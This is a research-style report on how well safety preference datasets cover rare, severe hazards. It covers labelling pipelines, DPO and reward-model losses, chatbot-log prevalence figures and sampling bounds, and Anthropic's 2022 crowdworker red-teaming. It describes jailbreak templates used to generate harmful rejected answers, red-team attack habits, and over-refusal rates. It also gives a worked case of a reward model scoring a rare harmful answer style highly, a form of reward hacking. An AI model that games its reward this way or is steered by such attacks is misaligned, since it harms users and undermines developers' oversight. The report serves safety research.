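# Coverage of rare, severe hazards in safety preference datasets

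## How safety preference data is made and what coverage means

A safety preference dataset compares answers that a language model might give to risky requests. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). Developers use these pairs in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text, to shape how the model responds to people. When a request is dangerous, the better answer is usually a refusal or a reply that helps only with the harmless part.

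The requests that could do the most damage, such as those asking for help with a chemical weapon, are rare in ordinary use, so a dataset that samples ordinary use contains few or none of them. Does a model tuned mostly on common harms behave safely on rare, severe ones? If not, which change to the data or the training objective helps?

### From a prompt to a pair

Developers can take prompts from logs of real conversations, pay people to attack a model, write prompts to fit a list of harms, or have another model generate them. This choice determines much of what a model can learn about rare hazards from the dataset, because labelling and training don't add missing prompts.

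Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, documented each step of one small pipeline. They drew 4,316 prompts from six public collections and set aside 3,020 for training, split almost evenly between everyday questions, harmless questions that look risky, and harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, answered every prompt three times, instructed once to answer directly, once to be careful, and once to decline anything that touched a sensitive subject. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, then filled in a form about each prompt and answer, with questions such as what the topic is, whether the prompt asks for a method, and whether the answer refuses. Eight fixed rules turned the form into one of five verdicts, listed here from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, and harmful compliance.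 Two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair only if their verdicts differ.

Of the 465 pairs that reached training, 373 put a helpful answer above a needless refusal and only 90 put a refusal above harmful help. The harmful collections supplied a third of the prompts but only 73 of the pairs. One of them, MaliciousInstruct, supplied 70 prompts but only four pairs. Some of these losses may come from a matching step that Lyu and Rahmani needed to compare two labelling methods. But ties will remove harmful prompts in any pipeline of this sort, because if a model already refuses a request under every instruction, there is no worse answer to pair with the refusal.

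The labelling had a similar weakness. On 200 prompts that six people had also annotated, Llama failed to return a usable form eight times, writing a refusal or a message of support instead. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so the overall success rate of 96% hid a 36% failure rate in one severe category.

Other developers make up for a shortage of bad answers by generating them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open NVIDIA model, describes two methods. One is to wrap a harmful prompt in a jailbreak template, which is text designed to bypass a model's safety training. The other is to prompt a model directly and keep the answers that a safety classifier flags. For harmless prompts, the rejected answer is a needless refusal. The better answer can also be model-generated. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals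 the model produced under a special instruction, and the developers chose the model's refusals.

Human annotators compared the responses in Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. For the harmless portion, crowdworkers working without a definition of harm tried to draw harmful replies out of a model, then picked the more harmful of two responses. The other was recorded as the chosen response. The auditors read about 4,200 of these chosen conversations and judged 11.8% acceptable, 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed to understand or to produce anything sensible, and 43.7% plainly harmful.

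A "chosen" answer is one judged better than the alternative it was compared with, as Lambert (2025) notes of preference data in general in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen answer is not always the safer one. In the 5,168 clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), between 39% and 46% of votes, depending on the safety criterion, went to an answer that scored no higher than the other answer on that criterion. Many of those may be ties between two safe answers. On harmlessness, the preferred answer was strictly worse in only 4% of cases.

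### What training does with a pair

One route from pairs to a safer model runs through a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Those scores then guide further training of the language model. The usual way to train a reward model borrows from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired contests in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is:

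loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of a probability computed from the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

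Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces the score with a quantity computed from the language model itself:

score of an answer = β · log(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy from before training)

The loss falls when the model shifts more towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. The constant β balances fitting the pairs against staying close to the frozen copy.

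Neither version of the loss includes a term for harm, so a pair about an insult and a pair about a nerve agent have equal weight in the average. A pair's effect on the model is scaled by σ(score of rejected − score of chosen), which depends on how wrong the model currently is about the order of the two answers, not on the consequences of a mistake. A hazard's share of the loss therefore depends largely on how often it appears in the data. If 10 pairs in 10,000 concern chemical weapons and every pair starts with the same loss, those 10 contribute a thousandth of the total.

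Developers often collect graded judgments but don't use the grades in training. Annotators in Anthropic's early work marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which Lambert notes was reduced to a binary choice for training. Lyu and Rahmani store the distance between two verdicts but leave it out of the loss. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses data that also labels each answer safe or unsafe, because the more helpful answer can be the unsafe one. Its method swaps the order of a pair when only the preferred answer is unsafe and drops the pair when both are. The binary label can correct which answer is preferred, but it doesn't show how unsafe an answer is.

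A low loss is also weak evidence of safe behaviour. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a DPO run on the first version of their small Brazilian-Portuguese model. By the end, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, yet it refused none of 16 harmful prompts kept out of training. The loss is computed by comparing two finished responses, but in use the model has to start its own response, and this model still started by complying.

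### Refusal and over-refusal

Two rates describe the result of safety training. The harmful response rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses because they resemble harmful ones. Lambert gives the example of early chat models that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program.

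Evaluators need to measure both how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives unsafe answers to toxic ones, because one rate does not predict the other across models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.032. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look risky and a set of toxic prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 0.80% and 0.16%.

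Within a single model, however, adding unsafe prompts to the training data tends to make it refuse safe prompts more often as well as unsafe ones. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with DPO, first on only the helpful portion of Anthropic's data and then on all of it. For GPT-2 Large, adding the harmless portion raised refusal of unsafe prompts from 0.08% to 61.24%, and refusal of safe prompts from 0.10% to 33.74%. Both rates also rose in the other two models. By contrast, training a much newer model on Lyu and Rahmani's preference pairs, most of which rank a helpful answer above a needless refusal, lowered refusal of harmless prompts from 45.19% to 40.82% and refusal of toxic prompts from 86.11% to 84.98%.

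The best-supported explanation for refusals of harmless prompts is that most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful intent from training prompts. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. A Llama 3 variant without safety training refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up prompts. After fine-tuning on only harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all of them. When the fine-tuning data also included harmless examples, it refused 71.37%, which fell to 45.38% after the researchers reworded the prompts to look very different from the originals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) similarly reports that toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic stay close together in a model's internal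 processing throughout safety training, so refusal spreads from the toxic prompts to the ones that only look toxic.

Adding harmless training examples reduces over-refusal, especially when they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general-purpose examples with 248 derived from the harmful prompts, and refusal of school mathematics problems dropped from 95.75% to 0.99%. However, successful attacks on one harmful benchmark rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. Menezes and colleagues kept the same 1,539 refusal examples and raised the share of general data from 10% to 50%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, while refusal of harmful prompts went from 16 out of 16 to 14 out of 16. The tests by Menezes and colleagues are tiny, and both teams trained mainly on example answers instead of preference pairs, so the exact figures will not transfer. Still, a developer who adds prompts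 about chemical weapons should probably add chemistry homework too, and report how refusal rates changed for both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Rare, severe, hard to recognise, new

People who worry about rare, dangerous requests in a dataset often conflate four properties that can occur separately. The examples below are deliberately mild and assume a dataset that already covers forgery, stalking and fraud in general terms.

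| Request | Rare in use | Severe | Hard to recognise | New to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a pedigree certificate for a racing pigeon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Track a partner's phone in secret | No | Yes | No | No |
| Write a warm landlord's reference, which the tenant will sign as the landlord | No | No | Yes | No |
| Run a refund scam on a payment app that launched last month | No | No | No | Yes |

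Some of the entries are debatable, but the general pattern holds. A category's rarity is relative to a source of prompts and is measured by prevalence, the share of all prompts in that source that fall into the category. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how often anyone asks. Difficulty depends on the reader. In the landlord's reference, for example, nothing in the text gives the tenant away. Novelty depends on the dataset.

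When a developer samples prompts from ordinary use, rare requests seldom appear in the sample, so they tend to be novel to the model. A developer can prevent this by deliberately writing prompts about rare hazards such as weapons. To test how a model handles novelty, a developer can leave a whole type of harm out of training. Disguising a prompt tests difficulty instead. A model that is fooled by a disguised request about a common crime has a real fault, but the failure isn't evidence of a gap in its coverage of rare hazards.

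### Three levels of coverage

Coverage here means the extent to which a dataset has enough varied examples of each hazard category and of each degree of severity for a model to learn from. A hazard category is a named type of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or chemical weapons. Coverage can fail at three levels.

A harm category may be missing altogether. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) checks six harm categories in French, Swahili and Hausa, and lists no native, translated or synthetic self-harm data for Hausa. Larger languages do not always have fewer gaps. French has no native data on misinformation, while Swahili has some from a collection about elections.

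A category may also be present but have too few examples. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which concerns models that read both images and text, measures evenness with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each category's share of the examples. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories gives a score from 0, when one category holds all the examples, to 1, when all categories are the same size. If one of ten categories holds 91% of the examples and the others hold 1% each, the score is about 0.22. The score doesn't depend on the dataset's total size, so a perfectly even dataset can still have only three examples in each category.

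A category may have many examples that are all very similar. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* favours candidates that differ greatly in meaning from those already selected. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds multilingual prompts from templates and counts the distinct entities used to fill them. One harmful set has between 2,731 and 4,387 distinct entities per language, and no single entity makes up more than 0.90% of the fills. This count doesn't measure variety in the template sentences themselves.

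Severity has to be counted separately from hazard category. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a test set of 1,100 items divided evenly among ten categories, but 451 of the items are critical, 450 high, 162 medium and 37 low in severity. This skew is deliberate, and readers can see it because the items have severity labels. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the prompts in Anthropic's harmless data range from what to spell in alphabet soup to violent crime. Those prompts have no severity labels, so anyone who wants to know how many concern the worst harms has to read them.

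## Ordinary chatbot traffic: WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

A developer who samples prompts from ordinary chatbot use needs to know how often those prompts are dangerous. The companies that run the largest chatbots rarely publish their users' conversations, so most public estimates come from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two logs that researchers collected by giving people free access to chatbots. Each log holds about a million conversations.

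### Who the users were

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a log of 1,039,785 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. The researchers let anyone use both models without an account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. The conversations came from 204,736 internet addresses, a rough count of users. About 22% of the users were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of the opening English prompts asked for creative writing or similar assistance.

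*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, and almost half were with Vicuna-13B, an open model from the same group. Most of the common topics concerned software. Some groups of prompts were so alike that Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted them in bulk.

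Neither dataset's users resemble the general public. Zhao and colleagues expect that most WildChat users work in or around IT, and suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. People also shared the link to the chatbot on Reddit.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) didn't offer users free access to a chatbot, but collected 142,808 conversations that people had published through the share links of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. WildChat's users agreed to publication before they typed anything, whereas these users decided afterwards which conversations to share. They probably held back many embarrassing or incriminating ones.

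### Unsafe shares by category

Both million-conversation logs include results from OpenAI's moderation classifier, a free service that scores text for several kinds of harm. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5%. In WildChat, it flagged 6.05% of user messages. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of those messages, but both classifiers flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier misses many toxic messages.

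| Category | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 3.40% |
| Violence | 0.79% | 0.95% |
| Harassment | 0.70% | 2.12% |
| Hate | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Weapons, hacking, fraud | no label | no label |

One message can fall into several categories. The columns also use different units. An LMSYS-Chat-1M conversation counts if any message in it, including a model reply, triggers the classifier. Zhao and colleagues don't state the unit of their WildChat breakdown, and its figure for sexual content is somewhat higher than the 5.35% of user messages that their main text implies. On either figure, sexual content is more than a hundred times as common as self-harm in WildChat.

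In ShareChat, the same moderation service flagged 2.9% of user messages, less than half of WildChat's rate. Yan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to what people choose to share. A few persistent users can also affect these rates. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one jailbreak prompt written to produce sexual stories, all by 211 users.

These shares are therefore accurate to within perhaps a factor of two or three for the common categories.

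### Hazards the classifiers had no label for

A hazard can appear in these counts only if the classifier has a label for it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the five top-level categories of OpenAI's classifier: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Detoxify detects insults, threats, obscenity and similar traits. A politely worded technical question about building a weapon fits none of these. If the question mentions hurting people, it may trigger the violence label, but then it is counted together with fight scenes from fan fiction.

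OpenAI introduced the labels "illicit" and "illicit/violent" for instructions on wrongdoing in September 2024 (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024), after both teams had finished collecting the logs described above. Running the newer classifier over those logs would help only partly. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines "illicit/violent" as advice on wrongdoing that refers to violence or to procuring a weapon, and lists no separate label for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A count under "illicit/violent" would therefore include both questions about buying a knife illegally and questions about biological weapons, with no way to tell them apart.

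One public collection does have a label for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. *sharetrawl*, a September 2026 extension of ShareChat, uses a cheap model to screen whole conversations and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade those that pass the screen. The label applies to 326 of 243,997 conversations, or about 1 in 750. That is probably far above the rate in private use, because people share what is outrageous or impressive, and the collection draws on forums and code repositories as well as web archives. The label is also a model's judgement and covers requests of very different severity. The maintainer had the stronger model grade 2,000 conversations that the screen had rejected, and it flagged one. That implies the screen missed about 76 conversations, but the 95% interval extends to 429, which is more than the number that carry the label.

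Publishers also remove some severe material on purpose. *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the August 2025 release of a larger WildChat, leaves out every conversation that OpenAI's classifier flagged for sexual content involving minors. The version its publishers recommend for most uses leaves out everything that either classifier flagged. A developer who starts from that version gets almost none of the labelled harms, but still gets any dangerous requests the classifiers missed.

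### What a random sample contains

If traffic had the same share of each category as WildChat, a random sample of 100,000 prompts would contain, on average, 5,930 sexual prompts, 790 violent ones, 140 hateful ones and 50 about self-harm. Fewer would become preference pairs. If the 50 self-harm prompts became pairs at the same rate as MaliciousInstruct prompts did in Lyu and Rahmani's pipeline, they would yield about three pairs.

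Now take a request that makes up one in a million prompts. This figure is an assumption, since no public log gives a reliable prevalence for the most dangerous requests. The expected number in the sample is 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1, and the chance of finding none is:

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

Finding at least one with 95% probability requires about 3 million prompts. Finding 50, as many as for self-harm, requires about 50 million, roughly nineteen times the number in WildChat.

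Finding none says little about how rare the request is. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence p at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 in 100,000

At that prevalence, a billion messages would include 30,000 such requests. This bound is optimistic for a real log because it assumes that prompts are independent and come from the same population as the deployed model's users. When 211 people write 3,903 prompts, a million messages provide less information than a million independent draws.

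Searching a log with a classifier finds more harmful prompts than sampling it at random. Markov and colleagues ran their current classifier over a large volume of OpenAI's traffic, where self-harm made up 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hate involving threats 0.017%. Annotators then labelled a mixture of random messages, messages with high scores and messages the classifier was most uncertain about. This method, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random selection.

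A 22-fold gain would turn 50 self-harm prompts into 1,100, but for a much rarer hazard with an expected 0.1 prompts, it would yield only 2.2. The search also depends on a classifier that already recognises the hazard. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real request of a kind that occurs once in a million messages. Markov and colleagues still had too few examples of some subcategories after several rounds, so they generated more with a language model. Developers can also pay people to attack a model by writing such prompts.

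### How a low average error hides the gap

Thin coverage of a hazard has little effect on the usual measures of a reward model, accuracy and average loss. If 50 of 100,000 preference pairs concern self-harm, a reward model that ranks all 50 backwards and every other pair correctly is still 99.95% accurate. If its scores for the two answers always differ by two points, its average loss is 0.128, compared with 0.127 for a model that ranks every pair correctly by the same margin. A test set drawn from the same traffic will not reveal the problem either, because self-harm is just as rare there.

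Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a general result about this. They assume that a true reward exists for every prompt and answer, that a reward model approximates it from data, and that training then finds a language model that is optimal for the reward model. Two quantities matter:

- **Error** is the average gap between the learned and the true reward over the training data, as a fraction of the true reward's full range.
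- **Regret** is how far the resulting language model falls short of the best achievable true reward, on a scale from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (the worst possible).

A data distribution is "safe" for a permitted error ε and a regret limit L if every reward model with error of at most ε leads to a language model with regret below L.

If the data gives every possible prompt-answer pair some probability, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe, but the required ε can be extremely small. The guarantee requires ε to be less than L times the probability of the rarest pair, divided by √2 and multiplied by a further factor of at most 1. With L = 0.1 and a rarest pair with a probability of one in a million, ε, the average error as a fraction of the reward's range, must be below about 0.00000007.

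For a fixed ε, many distributions are unsafe. If a badly behaved language model has regret of at least L, and the prompt-answer pairs it produces make up less than ε of the training data, then a reward model can give those pairs the highest possible score and match the true reward everywhere else. This reward model is wrong on less than ε of the data, and never by more than the full range, so its error is below ε. Yet the badly behaved language model gets the top score on every prompt, so it is optimal under this reward model.

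Fluri and colleagues' example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data looks like that, so a reward model could score such answers highly with almost no increase in its average error. If there are enough bad behaviours that share no answers, no dataset is safe. For example, with ε at 1% and a hundred such behaviours, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of the data.

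The emoji example involves a rare style of answer, whereas this report is about rare prompts. Regret is an average over prompts, so a mistake on a one-in-a-million request hardly affects it unless the true reward for the harmful answer is extremely negative. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 1, an ordinary bad answer 0, and a harmful answer to the rare request −1,000,000. A language model that is perfect except on that request then has an average reward of about 0. This is halfway between the best possible average, 1, and the worst, about −1, so its regret is about one half. A reward model could cause this failure with an average error of no more than one in a million.

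Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Fluri and colleagues show that the penalty doesn't remove the problem if every prompt has some bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. This holds whatever mix of prompts the developer chooses. When the starting model writes all the answers, adding prompts about rare hazards therefore doesn't guarantee that the problem is removed, because some harmful answers will still be almost absent from the data.

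These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to find it, and neural networks often do much better than the worst case. Fluri and colleagues describe the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. A low average error doesn't show developers that a reward model is reliable on hazards its data barely covers, so they would need a separate test for each hazard.

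### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Even a test devoted to one hazard may be too small to catch a failure that appears when millions of people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of such failures from tests in which none occurs. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that usually draws a refusal may draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p.

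To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest, which belong to the most dangerous prompts in the test. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, then extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10^−4.5, about 1 in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400.

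To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the tests, they measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and grading full answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% did.

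The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line method. Typical prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones for much the same reason that average accuracy is to rare hazards.

Small probabilities also add up over many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

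However, the method requires test prompts from the same distribution as those in deployment, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers adapt to the model. All 900 prompts in a forecast must also be about the hazard, so if one message in a million is about it, a developer would need about 900 million ordinary messages to find them. Ordinary traffic therefore doesn't supply even the small set of dangerous prompts that the method extrapolates from.

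### Whether rare harms deserve little data

There is a reasonable case for not adding examples of hazards that hardly anyone asks about. Data and annotators cost money, which could go toward common failures that affect more people. Extra refusal examples also tend to make a model refuse harmless requests.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, estimated how often models would fail in ordinary use by combining their refusal rates on a safety benchmark with how common each type of prompt is in WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the prompts about sexual content and 97.8% of those about self-harm. After weighting by prevalence, they estimated about 1,150 failures on sexual content per 100,000 messages, and about one on self-harm.

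But frequency leaves out how bad each failure is. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third term:

risk = failure rate × prevalence × severity

The numbers below are invented. Severity is in arbitrary units, with the common harm set to 1.

| | Failure rate | Prevalence | Failures per billion messages | Severity | Risk per billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
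| Rare, somewhat worse | 20% | 1 in a million | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Rare, far worse | 20% | 1 in a million | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

The rare harm outweighs the common one once its severity exceeds 100. A plot that could kill thousands of people easily exceeds that threshold when compared with most insults, but a rare kind of petty fraud may not. The objection therefore holds for many rare harms, but not for catastrophic ones.

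Severity is often the least certain of the three terms. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels on principled grounds. Estimates vary widely even for harms that can be measured in money. In a copyright example, Yu and colleagues used a typical court award of $31,591 to estimate a medium-sized platform's liability at about $10,000 a year. Awards at the high end reach about $2.9 million, which would multiply the estimate by more than 90.

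Prevalence is also uncertain and can change. If a sample of 100,000 prompts contains no example of a hazard, a cautious developer should run the formula with the upper bound of 3 in 100,000 as well as with the best guess. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online, so a weakness that few people know about today may be widely exploited next month.

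The formula also measures total risk, but a developer deciding what to collect needs to know how much risk the next batch of examples would remove. Suppose that 1,000 new examples would cut the failure rate on the common harm from 2% to 1.9%, or on the rare harm from 20% to 10%. Per billion messages, the first option prevents 1,000 failures of severity 1, and the second prevents 100 failures of the rare harm. If the rare harm has a severity of 10, both options remove the same amount of risk, even though the rare harm's total risk was only a tenth as large. If its severity is 10,000, the second option removes a thousand times as much risk as the first.

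Those gains depend on the model failing often on the rare hazard and on more data reducing those failures. If a model already refuses nearly all such requests because of its training on common harms, the extra examples achieve almost nothing, and the objection holds for that hazard.

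## Crowdworkers attacking a model: Anthropic's red-team data of 2022

A developer who finds few dangerous requests in ordinary traffic can pay people to write them. In red-teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can find and fix the failures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first large public collection of such attempts on a language model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 US workers between November 2021 and June 2022. A similar earlier collection had about 5,000 conversations.

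### How the workers attacked

Anthropic hired 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two websites for finding online workers. It instructed them to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions included a short list of example topics, but workers could choose their own. Workers briefly described their plan, then held a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one.

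Afterwards, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. Three reviewers later rated 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement between them and the original workers was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.32 for the five-point rating and 0.49 when ratings were split into success and failure. Ganguli and colleagues also tried asking workers how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could act on them, but saw no clear signal in the answers and didn't report them. The published data therefore contains no human rating of how severe the harm would have been. Each transcript has an automated harmlessness score, but the reward model that computes it was trained on workers' choices of which replies were more harmful, so the score doesn't measure how much damage a reply could do.

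The choices between replies became preference pairs in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dataset's core contains 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming, with about four comparisons per conversation. A second round of collection added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming, and a third added none from red-teaming. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest possible preference.

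Anthropic publishes the preference pairs and the red-team transcripts in the same repository. The pairs contain only text, while each transcript also comes with the worker's plan, the success rating, the automated score and details of the model. A developer who downloads only the pairs has no labels showing which hazards they cover.

Training on the attacks made models harder to attack. Ganguli and colleagues compared models of three sizes and found that those trained with a reward model built from the red-team data became more resistant with size, while models only shown examples of good behaviour in their prompt did not. However, the attacks in this test came from the same pool of workers, who chose topics in the same way. The result is therefore good evidence about the harms these workers often thought of, but provides little evidence about other harms.

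### What they asked for

Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag the same 1,000 conversations, about 3% of the collection, using a list of 20 topics. The five most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

The less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse. Reviewers also often used "Other", so the tag list did not cover many of the attacks that workers tried.

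The red-team data contains a different mix of harms from ordinary traffic. Sexual content is by far the largest flagged category in WildChat but is not among the five most common tags in the red-team data. Self-harm is scarce in both datasets.

As with chat logs, a hazard missing from a sample may still be present in the full collection. If these 1,000 conversations included no attack about biological weapons, for example, such attacks could still make up 0.3% of the collection, or about 117 conversations.

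### Why severe hazards were scarce

Pay gave workers one reason not to research unusual hazards. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data Bai and colleagues collected, by their estimate, received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whatever the topic. At $8.50 a set, or $1.70 a conversation, a worker who needed two minutes for each conversation would make $51 an hour. One who spent 15 minutes on each to research an unusual hazard would make $6.80 an hour, less than half of California's minimum wage at the time.

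Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers built attacks from a template that asked for insults, changing only the target and the insult's first letter. Each new combination counted as another attack but added almost no variety. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the habits of a few people had a large effect on the dataset.

The instructions probably also influenced which attacks workers tried, since "obnoxious" and "offensive" suggest insults more readily than weapons. To protect workers, Ganguli and colleagues told them to stay within their own tolerance for disturbing material and required no particular topic. This was sensible, but it presumably reduced the number of attacks about child abuse and self-harm.

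Other gaps came from what workers knew about the model. The models had learned partly from computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful programs. The researchers could have mentioned this possibility in the instructions, but kept them less prescriptive to encourage creativity. Anthropic's own staff also found a type of role-play attack that doesn't appear in the public data.

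Workers asked about explosives and illegal drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues doubted that the workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to evaluate the replies. They suggested that specialist organisations could test those areas. This weakness also affects the preference pairs. If a model gives two sets of instructions for something dangerous, one long and alarming but wrong, the other short and correct, an untrained worker could easily mark the correct one as less harmful. It would then enter the dataset as the chosen answer. Such errors are most likely for technical hazards, which include some of the most severe.

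Before publication, Ganguli and colleagues also deleted everything that an automated search flagged as possible personal data. They had found 916 attacks that sought personal information, such as addresses and identity numbers. Some of the details in the model's replies were clearly invented, but others were hard to check.

More recent evidence supports the view that instructions affect what red-teaming finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, into 45 versions and gave them to a model that wrote the attacks. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery".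 Their experiment measured how often automated attacks succeeded, so it is only indirect evidence about which topics people choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the instructions and the make-up of the team can influence which risks red-teaming covers, and warns that testers' failure to find a risk doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low.

Naming a severe hazard in the instructions would give a developer more prompts about that hazard, but fewer harmful answers to use as the rejected half of a preference pair. On GLM-5.2, a well-guarded open model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, compared with about 5% when they named loss of life or the manufacture of a particular poison.

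### How the skew affected models

In a 2024 audit, Chehbouni and colleagues found that most of the "chosen" answers they read were harmful or useless. Their automated grouping of the attackers' prompts produced ten main topics: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant prompts that would not provoke harm. Self-harm, terrorism and weapons did not form their own groups. Some prompts about them may fall within the larger groups, but pranks were evidently a more common theme than any of the three.

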